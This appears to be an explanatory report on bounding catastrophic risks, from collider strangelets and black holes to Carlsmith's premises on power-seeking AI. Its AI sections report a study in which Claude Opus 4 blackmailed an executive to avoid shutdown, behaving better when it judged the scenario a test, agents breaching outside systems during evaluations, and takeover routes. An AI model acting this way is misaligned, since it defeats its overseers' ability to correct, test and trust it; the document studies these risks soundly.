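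Protons and neutrons are made of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would also contain a third kind, the strange quark. Quarks of the same kind can't all occupy the same low-energy state, so mixing three kinds allows more of them to have low energy. But strange quarks are heavier, and their extra mass adds energy. Physicists could not calculate precisely enough to know whether a strangelet would be stable.

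The danger depends on the strangelet's electric charge. A positive strangelet would collect a cloud of electrons and sit harmlessly in a solid, as an ordinary nucleus does. A negative one would attract nuclei and might absorb them, and if it then became negative again, it would keep growing. In the scenario that Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) describe in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth when it reached about a third of a billionth of a gram. It might eventually consume the whole planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

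In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven panel of Jaffe, Busza and colleagues set out four conditions for such a disaster: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to matter, a collision would have to be able to produce one, and that strangelet would have to be negatively charged. They considered each condition unlikely. Searches had found no stable strange matter anywhere, and theory suggested that strangelets fall apart and that the most stable ones are positive. A violent collision is also a poor way to assemble something fragile. They thought RHIC was less likely to make a strangelet than older, lower-energy machines, which had already operated without harm.

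They admitted that the theory of quarks gives only imperfect predictions of complicated phenomena, but thought those predictions reliable where the safety margin was many orders of magnitude. They considered the theory sufficient to exclude the danger because a catastrophe would require several separate theoretical arguments to be wrong at once. They also looked for evidence that relied less on theory, as did Dar and colleagues.

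### Counting natural collisions

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. They have been striking the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei had occurred on its surface, each at least as energetic as those in an older Brookhaven accelerator. If any of these collisions had produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there, the Moon would have turned into strange matter. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years.

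If the lunar collisions were equivalent to RHIC's, the rule of three would put the risk over RHIC's lifetime below about 6 in 10^17. But RHIC collides gold nuclei, at higher energies. By the scaling laws that Jaffe and colleagues used, cosmic rays energetic enough to match RHIC are about 400,000 times rarer, and nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron. Together, these factors leave about 2.5 × 10^17 collisions between a heavy nucleus and an iron one, which raises the bound to about one in 400,000. The bound rises further if only gold-gold collisions count, because lunar rock contains very little gold.

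Dar and colleagues found a more serious difference in the speed of the debris. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris carries on at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet in that debris would have to survive many more collisions before it stopped, and almost any of them could break it up. At RHIC, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and stop intact in a magnet or a concrete wall. The Moon may therefore have survived only because any strangelets made there were moving too fast to stop intact.

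To close this gap, Dar and colleagues needed natural collisions that resemble those in a collider. They found them in interstellar space, where two cosmic rays of similar energy occasionally collide head-on. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the gas until the gas formed a star. The strangelet would then consume the star, causing an explosion similar to the supernovae that astronomers can count.

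Let p be the chance that one RHIC-type collision produces a slow strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that over ten billion years, cosmic rays would leave an average of about 10^16 × p strangelets in the material of a star like the Sun. A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10^10 stars, so the number of stars destroyed each year would be

(2.5 × 10^10) × (10^16 × p) / 10^10 = 2.5 × 10^16 × p

A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years. Dar and colleagues argued that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised this rate by half, adding 0.0025 a year, so p must be below 10^−19. With 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, RHIC's annual risk is below two in a billion, and its risk over ten years is below two in 100 million. Ord and colleagues applied their formula to this 30-step argument.

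The supernova bound has a gap too. If strangelets decay after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second, those made in space would disappear long before they reached a star, but one made at RHIC might still reach solid matter. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. They also acknowledged that anyone can get around the lunar bound by making enough unlikely assumptions about strangelets, but replied that such assumptions only make the evidence from nature unusable and do not make a disaster at RHIC any more likely.

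### How to read the bounds

Kent collected the published bounds for a ten-year run. They differ by a factor of 500,000, depending on the natural record used and the assumptions about how strangelets form and behave.

| Evidence and assumptions | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Supernovae, rapid destruction of the Earth (Dar and colleagues) | 2 in 100 million | – |
| Supernovae, slow destruction of the Earth (Dar and colleagues) | 2 in a million | – |
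| Survival of the Moon, least cautious case (Jaffe and colleagues) | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |
| Survival of the Moon, intermediate case (Jaffe and colleagues) | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious case (Jaffe and colleagues) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Both groups at first described their results in very reassuring terms. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". This figure was the average time the machine would take to produce one dangerous strangelet at the maximum risk their bound allowed. Kent pointed out that the bound therefore allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth during such a run. If the risk were at that maximum, two in a billion a year, the probability over 500 million years would be about 63 per cent.

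In the first version of the Brookhaven review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that their two weaker lunar bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". One of those bounds allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. They withdrew the wording after Kent criticised it. In the revised version, they decline to say what risk would be acceptable and base their conclusion on the theoretical arguments. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response. He was more troubled by the politics, because he understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

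Kent objected that a bound on the risk from RHIC reassures people only if they would still go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows. How low the bound should be is a question about evidence standards, and he wanted it settled before the experiment. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. He wrote that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct, and that all the bounds are consistent with this.

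The bounds also depend on assumptions about strangelets, and neither group estimated how likely those assumptions were to be wrong. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) described possible flaws in the bounds but noted that these flaws did not affect the theoretical arguments. The two lines of evidence are still not independent, because physicists used theory to derive the bounds, and a failure of the theory could affect both.

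### Black holes and old stars

People worried most that the Large Hadron Collider would produce microscopic black holes. It could do so only if gravity is much stronger at very short distances than standard theory predicts, as it is in some theories with extra dimensions of space. Giddings and Mangano answered this fear in 2008 with the three layers of argument from the previous section.

They began with the standard prediction that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. Nobody has observed this radiation, so they then supposed that the prediction was wrong and the black hole was stable. It would start out far smaller than an atom and would meet very little matter to swallow. In many of the theories they examined, it would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to noticeably affect the Earth.

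For the remaining theories, in which a black hole would grow faster, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of burnt-out stars. If the collider can make black holes, so can cosmic rays. Those made when cosmic rays hit the Earth could be moving fast enough to pass straight through it, so the Earth's survival is little evidence that such black holes are harmless. A white dwarf can stop them because it packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. Under any theory in which a black hole would consume the Earth before the Sun dies, trapped black holes would destroy white dwarfs or neutron stars long before they reached the age of some that astronomers have observed.

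The second and third layers rely on the same physics of how black holes grow. That would normally be a weakness, but here many mistakes in it should at least partly cancel out. If black holes swallow matter faster than Giddings and Mangano calculated, the Earth would be in more danger, but the old white dwarfs should also have disappeared sooner.

### Why survivors see a clean record

The Brookhaven review also considered whether a collision could tip empty space into a different, more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees counted the natural collisions whose effects would already have reached the Earth, and found about 10^47 comparable to RHIC's. Jaffe and colleagues divided RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions by this number and put the risk below 2 in 10^36.

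In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom described in *Nature* a gap in RHIC's safety argument, which concerns this kind of reasoning. Suppose that a natural disaster destroys any given place once in 100 million years on average. The Earth's chance of lasting 4.5 billion years would be about 3 in 10^20. But if the universe has enough planets, a few will last that long by luck, and anyone who studies the question must live on one of them. This effect, the anthropic shadow described at the start of the report, makes the figure of 2 in 10^36 unreliable.

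Tegmark and Bostrom's correction uses the Earth's formation date, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters were frequent, few places would survive long enough for a planet to form late, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. With one disaster per 100 million years, each additional billion years would reduce the number of surviving places about 22,000-fold, and observers on a planet as young as the Earth would be extremely rare. With one disaster per billion years, the reduction would be less than threefold, and the Earth's age would be much less surprising.

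Tegmark and Bostrom used estimates of when planets form to conclude, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years. Natural collisions greatly outnumber those in an accelerator, and a thousandfold difference is enough to put the accelerator's risk below one in a trillion a year, which is their bound. This bound is much weaker than 2 in 10^36, but it allows for the bias.

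Evidence from distant objects avoids the problem, because people on Earth would still be alive to notice if strangelets blew up stars in distant galaxies or black holes consumed distant white dwarfs. The Moon's survival is less useful as evidence. Dar and colleagues thought that a runaway strangelet could make a planet explode like a supernova, and an explosion as close as the Moon might leave nobody to record it.

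Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argue that unobservable catastrophes do not bias estimates made from the historical record. In an older example by the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, and they all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, the Earth's survival seems to be evidence for a universe without frequent disasters, because survival would be far more likely in such a universe.

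Those who think the bias is real can reply that if enough prisoners faced firing squads, a few would survive by luck, and each would be tempted to draw the same conclusion. The two sides disagree about whether a survivor may reason from the fact that he in particular survived. If he may, he has strong evidence that the marksmen meant to miss. If he knows only that some prisoner survived, he has learned almost nothing, because with enough prisoners that was bound to happen. The answer matters little for colliders, because Tegmark and Bostrom's bound allows for the bias and the evidence from distant stars is not subject to it.

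### What humanity's age can prove

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall applied similar reasoning to the human species in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant chance μ of wiping out the species each year, its chance of lasting that long would be

(1 − μ)^200,000

If the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes were one in 14,000, the chance of our species surviving its roughly 200,000 years so far would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At an annual risk of one in 87,000, the chance would be about 10 per cent, so the true risk is probably below that too. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, which gives a bound of about one in 870,000 by the same 10 per cent standard. That bound is less strict than it looks,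 because it counts the genus as surviving even when individual human species, such as the Neanderthals, died out.

These bounds could suffer from the same bias as inferences from the Earth's survival. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors modelled this bias and concluded that it was unlikely to change their results much. They also found the bounds consistent with the extinction rate of other mammals, which people can observe without dying out themselves.

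Unusually, the method covers even natural dangers that nobody has thought of, because an unknown kind of eruption or disease could also have struck during the same 200,000 years. But the record covers only dangers that were present throughout, and Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors exclude nuclear war, biological warfare and climate change caused by humans. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. By the rule of three, that period without a nuclear catastrophe gives an upper bound of nearly 4 per cent a year, which is too high to be reassuring. Cosmic rays could stand in for a collider because they produce similar collisions, but a nuclear arsenal has no natural equivalent.

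## Testing the premises when the conclusion cannot be tested

Advanced AI has no natural equivalent either, and researchers cannot let AI systems try to take control from humanity to see whether they would succeed. But the argument that AI poses this danger has several premises, some of which researchers can test separately.

Probability theory gives the rule for combining the results. If a disaster happens only when A, B and C are all true, then

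P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

An analyst gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. When a test changes one probability, the analyst multiplies again.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on such risks. He was worried about AI systems that make plans. Power helps with almost any plan, so a system with faulty objectives might try to gain power over people and keep it. His argument has six premises, listed here with the probabilities he gave them in 2021:

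- *Feasibility* (65 per cent): it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy.
- *Incentives* (80 per cent): people have strong incentives to build such systems.
- *Difficulty* (40 per cent): it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
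- *Damage* (65 per cent): some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
- *Disempowerment* (40 per cent): the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- *Catastrophe* (95 per cent): this loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future.

The product is about 5 per cent. Much of Carlsmith's doubt about difficulty came from the possibility that strongly penalising power-seeking in training would remove most of it. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. He gave disempowerment only 40 per cent because $1 trillion in damage, roughly equal to six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of ending human control.

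He called these numbers subjective and unstable. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and when he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. The note does not break the new figure down by premise, so the list above gives his 2021 estimates.

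### Recalculating after a test

If experiments persuaded Carlsmith to double the probability of the difficulty premise, from 40 to 80 per cent, and the other premises stayed the same, the total would also double, to about 10 per cent. Confirming a premise that already looks likely raises the total less. If engineers built such a system tomorrow, feasibility would rise from 65 to 100 per cent, and the total would rise by only about half, to 7.9 per cent. Someone who considers both feasibility and incentives settled gets 9.9 per cent from the remaining four numbers, without any new evidence about whether AI systems seek power.

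Raising a premise's probability from 40 to 80 per cent takes strong evidence. The odds must rise from 2:3 to 4:1, so the test result must be six times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. A result that is only twice as likely would raise the premise to 57 per cent and the total to 7.3 per cent.

The same evidence may also change the probabilities of the other premises. A series of frightening failures would make difficulty more probable, but it might also push governments and companies to act, which would make disempowerment less probable. If the first probability doubled and the second halved, the overall probability would stay at 5 per cent.

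The total is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to build one. Carlsmith thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

### Do long chains give low numbers?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's numbers then implied a 25 per cent chance of getting through the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

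Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned of human extinction, named this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who splits an event into enough stages can make it look unlikely. They also fail to imagine how much they would learn if the early stages came true. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his estimated chance of winning the fifth should rise. A listed stage may also turn out to be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method.

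Soares applied the objection to AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^n. This is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three, and he noted that 5 per cent falls between them.

Carlsmith anticipated the problem and also tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 per cent. The product was again about 5 per cent. This is some evidence that the number of premises did not determine his answer, but he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises.

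Soares ran the same check on his own estimate of catastrophe and got 77 per cent with three steps and 69 per cent with six. He blamed the fallacy for the difference and thought both figures too low. But eight points is small compared with the gap of more than 60 points between him and Carlsmith, which must come mostly from their different beliefs about AI.

The premises show where such disagreements lie. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, reviewed the same six premises.

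| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Multiplying their probabilities for the premises gives a result about 330 times smaller than Soares's, but feasibility, incentives and difficulty together account for less than a factor of two of that gap. Disempowerment alone accounts for a factor of 19. It is also the hardest premise to test, so even very good experiments on today's AI systems would leave most of this disagreement unresolved.

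When asked directly, the superforecasters put the overall risk at 1 per cent, five times the product of their six answers. Figures that summarise a group don't have to multiply exactly, but the gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict.

Multiplication is still valid, since the formula is a theorem. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defended the method after Yudkowsky used Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as a bad example. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, as the formula requires. He agreed that it is hard to imagine having already seen several surprising things happen, and admitted that the "other" categories in his first version alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failure because there were so many of them. But businesses routinely break a sale into steps to predict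 how many visitors will buy, and he thought their estimates were better than a guess at the total. He wanted many more examples before anyone decided whether the method helps or hurts.

In his answer to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims do consist of many separate parts. For example, someone who predicts that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, just after you win the lottery, should multiply the probabilities of the three events. An analyst should divide an argument where its real uncertainties are. If one underlying cause would make several premises true together, the analyst should make that cause a premise.

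### Links hidden inside a premise

The opposite mistake is to use too few steps. Readers of a vivid story can miss a weak step that they would have noticed in a longer list. Carlsmith worried that his argument described "a very specific way things could go", and that such forecasts are usually wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with had chosen to work on the subject because they were already concerned.

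Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks such a link is hidden in the premises about difficulty and damage. He separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but its defenders mostly offer support for the first two, which are weaker. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

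The word "misaligned" can hide the same gap. On common definitions, an AI system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, because it would have a goal that nobody wanted. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give human control far too little weight, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad wants evidence that training produces faults that large.

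This is a good objection to anyone who goes directly from "misaligned" to "catastrophic". It applies less to Carlsmith's version, which gives separate probabilities to a trillion dollars of damage and to total disempowerment. He also allowed that developers might remove a system's most harmful tendencies while it still sought power in milder ways. A critic could split the difficulty premise again by how serious the misalignment is, but would then have to guard against the multiple-stage fallacy, for example by estimating the total with and without the extra step and explaining any difference.

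### When the first real trial is fatal

Yudkowsky and Soares present a much more confident argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to four claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence (AI far more capable than people); systems made this way would not be aligned with human survival; a misaligned superintelligence would overpower human oversight; and the first lethal failure would be final.

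Part of the confidence comes from the number of possible routes to disaster. In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares considered unlimited hacking ability, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown physics easily sufficient for an AI system to defeat humanity. If there were five independent routes and each had only a 20 per cent chance of being open, the chance that at least one was open would be

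1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

The real figure would be lower if the routes depended on the same abilities, because then they would tend to be open or closed together. Extra routes also support only one of the four claims, that AI could overpower people. All four still have to be true, and if each has a probability of 90 per cent, the probability that all are true is 66 per cent.

If the first lethal failure is final, that limits what anyone can learn from testing. Engineers usually improve a design by studying its failures. But every AI system that people have tested and survived either could not kill them or did not try. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore see the first system that could defeat humanity as the first real trial, and if it fails, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. In Barrett and colleagues' account of the argument, a misaligned system would also hide its aims until people had lost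 control, so there would be no usable warning.

Soares doubted that AI would cause many large but survivable accidents before a catastrophe. He thought the usefulness of thinking can jump as its quality improves. For example, a million hours of work by six-year-olds cannot replace 100,000 hours by trained software engineers. AI might similarly go quickly from being unable to do serious damage to being able to kill everyone, leaving little time for a trillion-dollar accident. He also expected people to fail to act on any warning they got. Covid-19, which cost $10 trillion, was a warning about pandemics, but he predicted that governments would still not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

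Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling. He was also considering a higher probability for disempowerment, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI may well lose control completely. But he rejected the idea of a "big red deploy button" that somebody presses once without any data. Developers release systems to a few users, watch what goes wrong and withdraw access when they see problems. He expected years of work with systems advanced enough to reveal the real difficulties, just as the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and it took time before one could cross the Atlantic.

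Carlsmith also thought that people would react to a bad enough accident. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were far smaller disasters than Covid, yet he thought nuclear accidents had helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, perhaps by more than was wise. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he expected research bans and even threats of war against countries that kept building large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds, but thought it was too specific an outcome to expect.

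Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, makes a more optimistic case for gradual development. *Why They Disagree* reports that he expects new attacks and defences to develop together. An AI system that tried to manipulate someone would first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would work like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. The two men agree about what AI can do now and consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

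The case for gradual deployment is strong where failures are visible. If an AI system steals money or seizes control of a computer network, people can study the failure and correct it. But Carlsmith points out that people will have less time to learn from each failure if AI speeds up AI research, and that a system with long-term aims might behave well for years after its release because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk. Its clean record would then resemble the test results in Littlewood and Wright's example, where a broken oracle passed every response.

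### Experiments on the difficulty premise

Researchers have often trained simple systems that learned the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent was trained to harvest trees in a place that had many. It learned to chop as fast as possible, and it destroyed the forest when researchers moved it somewhere new. A third was supposed to minimise the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and did so by putting a bucket over its head.

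These results support the difficulty premise, because they show that good performance in training does not guarantee that a system has learned the intended goal. Applying them to systems trained on much of what humanity has written, however, means extrapolating from small agents in games. Thorstad argues that broader training makes such mistakes rarer and that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

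The refusal shows that the model could recognise the moral problem. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do when it has a task, the means to act and a reason to misbehave. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied that situation in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by giving 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one test, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs.

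In another version, the researchers told the model to consider whether it was being tested. It used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats the ability to tell training from deployment as a separate step in the argument for catastrophe. If models behave better when they think they are being tested, ordinary safety tests will underestimate the problem.

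The blackmail experiment is closer to the feared behaviour than a game with keys, but the researchers had built a situation in which blackmail was an obvious way for the model to avoid being shut down. It shows that a capable model can choose a harmful act that its developers tried to train out of it. The experiment did not measure how often real work produces such situations, or test whether a model that threatens one executive would ever try to take power from everyone.

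### Incidents and a laboratory trial

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security evaluations. These incidents are relevant to the damage premise because the agents gained unauthorised access to systems outside the laboratory. But the harm was nowhere near $1 trillion. The agents were also working on hacking tasks, and attacking the wrong target during such a task differs from seeking power for its own sake or for a long-term plan.

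The incidents are also relevant to the argument about the first trial, because people survived these failures, detected them and could study them, as the defenders of gradual deployment expect. Both companies paused some of their work for a few weeks. This is more than Soares predicted and much less than the bans Carlsmith imagined after a disaster, but the incidents were also far smaller than those Soares and Carlsmith were discussing.

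Carlsmith's estimate leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. One argument about such misuse depends on several premises, including that AI would help novices do the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues tested this premise in a randomised trial, published in February 2026, of 153 people with little laboratory experience. In the group with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without it.

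These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. The 95 per cent margin of error for the difference is roughly 7.5 percentage points either way, so the trial cannot rule out that AI help nearly doubles the success rate. It does make a very large benefit to novices unlikely, at least with the mid-2025 models that the participants used. Applying the result to later models, or to people who already have some training, requires a further assumption.

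### Choosing a test that could change minds

Some researchers have tried to agree in advance on which observations would matter. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project between a group sceptical of AI catastrophe and a group concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts, and they typically spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. Together, the groups looked for *cruxes*, events mostly checkable by 2030 that would be expected to change each group's estimate the most. The two sides hardly moved closer, according to *Why They Disagree*, but other people can still use the list of cruxes to decide what to watch for.

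A test can be a crux only if its result could go either way. Suppose that someone gives the difficulty premise 40 per cent and expects a one in four chance of a result that would raise it to 80. The other result must then lower it to about 27 per cent, because the average of the possible answers has to equal the starting figure:

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.27 ≈ 0.40

People who would become more concerned if an experiment had an alarming result should become less concerned if it finds nothing. The exception is people who expected a clean result even from a dangerous system. For example, a clean record will hardly reassure those who think a misaligned AI would hide its aims until it could win. But they cannot count every clumsy, visible failure as confirmation, because they expect the most dangerous systems not to fail that way.

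## Where argument alone goes wrong

People who can test only some of an argument's premises have to judge the rest by how convincing they seem. But being convinced is good evidence only if false arguments are usually less convincing than true ones, and someone who doesn't know the subject often can't count on that.

### Arguments the listener cannot check

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient Near East, when he was young. It seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him of Velikovsky's theory again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other unorthodox authors. Several argued as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood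 could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe and ignores clever arguments against it, even when he can't find the mistake in them.

He defends this with probability theory. Suppose that one in 100 unorthodox theories of ancient history is true, and that a skilled writer can convince a layman nine times in ten whether the theory is true or false. A layman who finishes the book convinced should still give the theory one chance in 100. Now suppose that true theories convince a specialist just as often, but false ones only one time in 20. When the specialist is convinced, the probability rises to

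(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The people who defend a long argument are also an unrepresentative sample of those who have looked at it. If 1,000 people start reading a ten-step argument, and a fifth of the remaining readers give up in disbelief at each step, about 107 reach the end. They all accept the conclusion and can truthfully say that everyone who has studied the whole argument agrees with it.

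Alexander does not recommend ignoring arguments in general. He trusts his own reasoning except on notoriously deceptive topics in fields he knows little about. He thinks people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that a universally held belief is false.

Experts can be gullible too. A law student who commented on the essay had studied compulsory sterilisation in the United States, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Buck v. Bell*. Almost everyone involved had convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. The only dissenting justice, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons.

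Alexander also goes further than his justification supports. He says he refuses to admit even the slightest possibility that the clever argument is right, but the calculation only justifies leaving the probability where it was before he heard the argument. One chance in 100 is a poor reason to rewrite a history book, but it is five times the probability at which the owner of the cracked dam should drain the reservoir. An owner who can't judge an alarming argument should therefore pay a second engineer to check it.

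### One chain of reasoning or several perspectives

People may give a single argument too much influence even when they can follow every step. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways of combining considerations. *Sequence thinking* means putting everything into one model, with a best guess for each step, and accepting the result. *Cluster thinking* means looking at the decision from several perspectives and limiting each one's influence according to how robust it is, meaning how likely its conclusion is to survive further information and thought.

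Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then reduces the estimates to allow for doubt. Karnofsky halves the vaccination estimate twice, which leaves a quarter of it. He cuts the space estimate by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent in turn, because the calculation is speculative, the organisation may be incompetent, experts prefer the other charity, and charities like the other one have a better record. This leaves one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other one, which it could easily be, given how many people might one day live in space.

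A cluster thinker counts the speculative calculation as one point in favour of the space charity, but gives it little weight, however large the number. They choose the vaccination charity because expert opinion and track record favour it, and these are more robust than the calculation.

Karnofsky expects cluster thinking to produce better decisions, partly because a single bad estimate can ruin a long chain of estimates. The economist Robin Hanson justified signing up for cryonics with ten propositions, each of which he thought 50 to 80 per cent likely. If one of them deserved a probability of one in 100,000, his overall estimate would be far too high, however careful he was with the other nine. Karnofsky also points out that good forecasting systems combine several models, and that if one component gave a result ten billion times larger than the others, the programmers would look for a bug.

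He also imagines a drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height would have enormous expected value. Discounting the result for drunkenness is not a reliable safeguard, because the drunk person also has to choose the discount. A fixed limit on how much weight such a calculation can have is safer.

But Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking even more than it needs cluster thinking. When an argument is set out in explicit steps, other people can find the faulty one, and the argument can lead to conclusions that conventional wisdom would have blocked. He at first resisted arguments about global catastrophic risks because they looked like naive chains of logic, but later decided that they had more research behind them than he had realised. In some parts of science and engineering, a chain of logic can be so robust that other perspectives hardly matter. The 1946 calculation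 about igniting the atmosphere comes close to this, since nobody could have answered Teller's question from the track record of earlier explosives.

Cluster thinking is particularly weak on unprecedented catastrophes. Track records and common sense will nearly always suggest that nothing of the kind will happen, because it never has. If they can always outweigh a new argument, nobody will act before the first disaster. Karnofsky answers that people can make an argument more robust by supporting its estimates better and by reaching the same conclusion through different kinds of reasoning. People who warn of a danger can do at least some of this.

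### The mugger's offer

The rule of maximising expected value has no such limit, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows how someone could exploit this. In its dialogue, a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal finds the larger promise even harder to believe.

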